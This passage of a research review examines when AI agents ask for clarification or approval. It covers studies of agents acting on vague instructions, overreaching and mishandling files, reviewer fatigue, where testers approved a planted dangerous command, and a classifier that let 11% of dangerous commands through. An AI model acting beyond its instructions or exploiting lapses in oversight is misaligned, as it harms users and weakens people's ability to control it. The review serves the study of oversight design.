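Tang and colleagues also tested whether four current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, asked about the facts that mattered. They paired many of these facts with others that sounded just as important but didn't change the best plan. Before submitting a first plan, three of the models learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. The fourth, GLM-5.3 Flash, hardly asked any questions. On most of the largest tasks, this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task there but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

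When some facts were hidden, 58–98% of the models' first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5–28% when the models had every fact from the start. An agent can fail in this way even if none of its probabilities are badly calibrated, because it doesn't know which question to ask.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, used tasks closer to the outage example. They gave coding agents 69 kinds of routine operations work, such as rolling back a release or silencing an alert, and worded each in 32 ways. When the instructions named the exact target, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest references to the target, such as "the old one", the rate fell to 8.6%. Even then, every combination of model and software acted in at least 36% of cases.

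Higher stakes hardly changed the agents' behaviour. They acted in 65.5% of cases when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread through a shared or live system. Under Chow's rule, they should have asked much more often in the second situation. The study used Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, which are weaker than today's best models, and only the wording of the request indicated the stakes.

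The software around a model also affects how often the agent asks the user questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex program but in only 10.5% in the open-source program OpenCode, where it more often stopped without asking. Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in tool for asking the user explains the difference. If so, a designer should add such a tool before working on a better trigger.

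Several researchers have built triggers for unclear requests. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the model rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves unspecified, separately from its confidence in its next action. If the rating reaches a set level, the model must ask for clarification. This method did better than existing approaches on several benchmarks.

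Edwards and Schuster's *Ask or Assume?* (2026) reports that a system of cooperating agents asked few questions on simple coding tasks and more on complex ones. However, *CONTRA* (2026) finds that this system often misses necessary questions, as do agents that decide for themselves. Its own method collects many possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, this method gave the best balance between asking what was needed and not asking too much for all four agents tested.

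A trigger based on falling confidence could fire too late for the answer to help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) finds that clarifying the goal of a long task loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while clarifying an input remains useful until about halfway. Past the halfway point, asking any kind of question led to worse results than never asking. An agent therefore needs a separate check at the start for questions about the goal.

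### Approval rules and tired reviewers

Most deployed agents use simpler rules based on the type of action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its coding agent asked by default for approval before every file write and shell command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several ways to ask less often. A person can approve a whole plan at once, always allow certain commands, or let the agent do anything inside a sandbox (an area closed off from other systems). The sandbox works only if somebody has set it up correctly.

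If an agent asks for approval often, people soon stop reading the requests. Claude Code's users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

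This changes when asking is worthwhile. Suppose 5% of the commands an agent is unsure about are dangerous. If the reviewer always catches the dangerous ones, asking is worthwhile when running a dangerous command is at least 20 times as bad as asking a question. That threshold rises to about 147 times if the reviewer catches 13.6% of them, and to 400 times if the reviewer catches 5%. Every needless question therefore makes later ones less useful. The triggers described so far leave out this effect because they are based on burdens and benefits that don't depend on earlier questions.

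The form of approval requests may matter as much as their number. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of single commands. They may have more opinions about plans, but a plan also shows what the agent intends to achieve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had turned off approval requests, and in 31, the request showed a command without explaining its effects.

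Anthropic replaced most approval requests with a classifier, which it made the default for many users in August 2026. The classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks one, the agent tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval. This escalation trigger uses the type of action and doesn't need an estimate of the agent's chance of success.

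In the same test, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, but as the programmer Simon Willison points out, the other 11% still got through. The comparison comes from the company that sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

Rules written by a company's own staff may not work well. In a randomised study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), rules that users wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving actions as they came up, among the first 94 participants. Only 16 people were in the group that wrote rules, so the true difference could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. People who approved actions one by one refused about 60% of the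 overreaching ones, so Anthropic's figure of 13.6% doesn't apply to every kind of request.

A trigger that learned from past approvals could also wrongly treat them as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or a wish to keep moving. The agent would then ask less and less about the actions that nobody was checking.

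### An experiment that would compare them

No study has built all these triggers into the same agent. A good test could start from the 69 kinds of task that Ji and colleagues built, because each runs in a container that researchers can reset and a program scores the result. Researchers would pause the agent just before its first action that changes anything and collect the inputs for every trigger. Then they would run the case twice, once letting the agent act and once handing the case to a person.

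They would then know the loss from acting and from escalating in every case, which a company can't learn from its own records. They could calculate the total loss for any trigger from the same data, without running the agent again. Each of the 2,208 task versions would need nine extra model calls, one each for the probability, the range, the scenarios and the losses, and five for repeated answers. That is about 20,000 calls in total.

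Each trigger has to rank the cases, so that all of them can escalate the same share.

| Trigger | Escalate first the cases with |
|---|---|
| Calibrated threshold | the highest expected loss from acting, minus that from asking |
| Credal set | the same difference at its highest, using the range prompt or five runs |
| Robustness | the fewest scenarios in which acting stays within the limit, compared with asking |
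| Info-gap | the smallest tolerated error, measured against the usual size of the error |
| Maximin | the highest worst loss from acting, compared with asking |
| Minimax regret | the highest largest regret from acting, compared with asking |
| Action type | irreversible actions or changes to shared systems |
| Random choice | no order |

Maximin and minimax regret would give many cases the same rank if every case had the same scenarios and losses. The agent should therefore be able to remove a scenario when a check rules it out. It can break any remaining ties at random.

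For the unfamiliar tasks, the researchers would hold out 23 of the 69 kinds at a time. They would correct the probabilities and write the scenarios using only the other 46, then repeat this twice so that each kind was held out once. The people who write the scenarios must not see the held-out tasks. The model's training data may still include similar work, so some tasks should use invented tools whose commands don't do what their names suggest.

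When two triggers are compared, their escalation rates should be equal across the whole mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases, not within each group. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases are familiar and the agent would be wrong in 90 of them, while 100 are unfamiliar and it would be wrong in 60. Suppose also that people always answer escalated questions correctly. A trigger that escalates all 100 unfamiliar cases and 100 random familiar ones prevents about 70 errors, while one that escalates 200 cases at random prevents about 30. If each question adds 1 to the total loss and each remaining error adds 4, the losses are about 520 and 680. But if both triggers had to escalate exactly 20% of each group, the first would also prevent only about 30 errors, and the comparison would not show the benefit of recognising unfamiliar cases.

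The researchers should repeat the comparison at several escalation rates, such as 10%, 20% and 40%, with the losses fixed beforehand. They should also set each trigger's cut-off using only familiar cases, as a company would have to, and count how many questions the agent asks when unfamiliar cases arrive.

Simulated people can answer most of the questions, but they have to be as unhelpful as real people. Tang and colleagues found that after a wrong plan, real people left out the fact that would correct it in 43% of replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. A smaller group of engineers should answer some of the questions, each working with only one trigger, so that if a trigger tires them, the effect is included in that trigger's total loss. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting a few wrong proposals and blocking them before they take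 effect, which would show whether the engineers were still paying attention.

Finally, the agent with the calibrated threshold should see the same scenario list before it gives its probability, so that no trigger does better only because its agent had the list. The researchers should also report results separately for the unfamiliar cases that the list happened to cover and those it missed.
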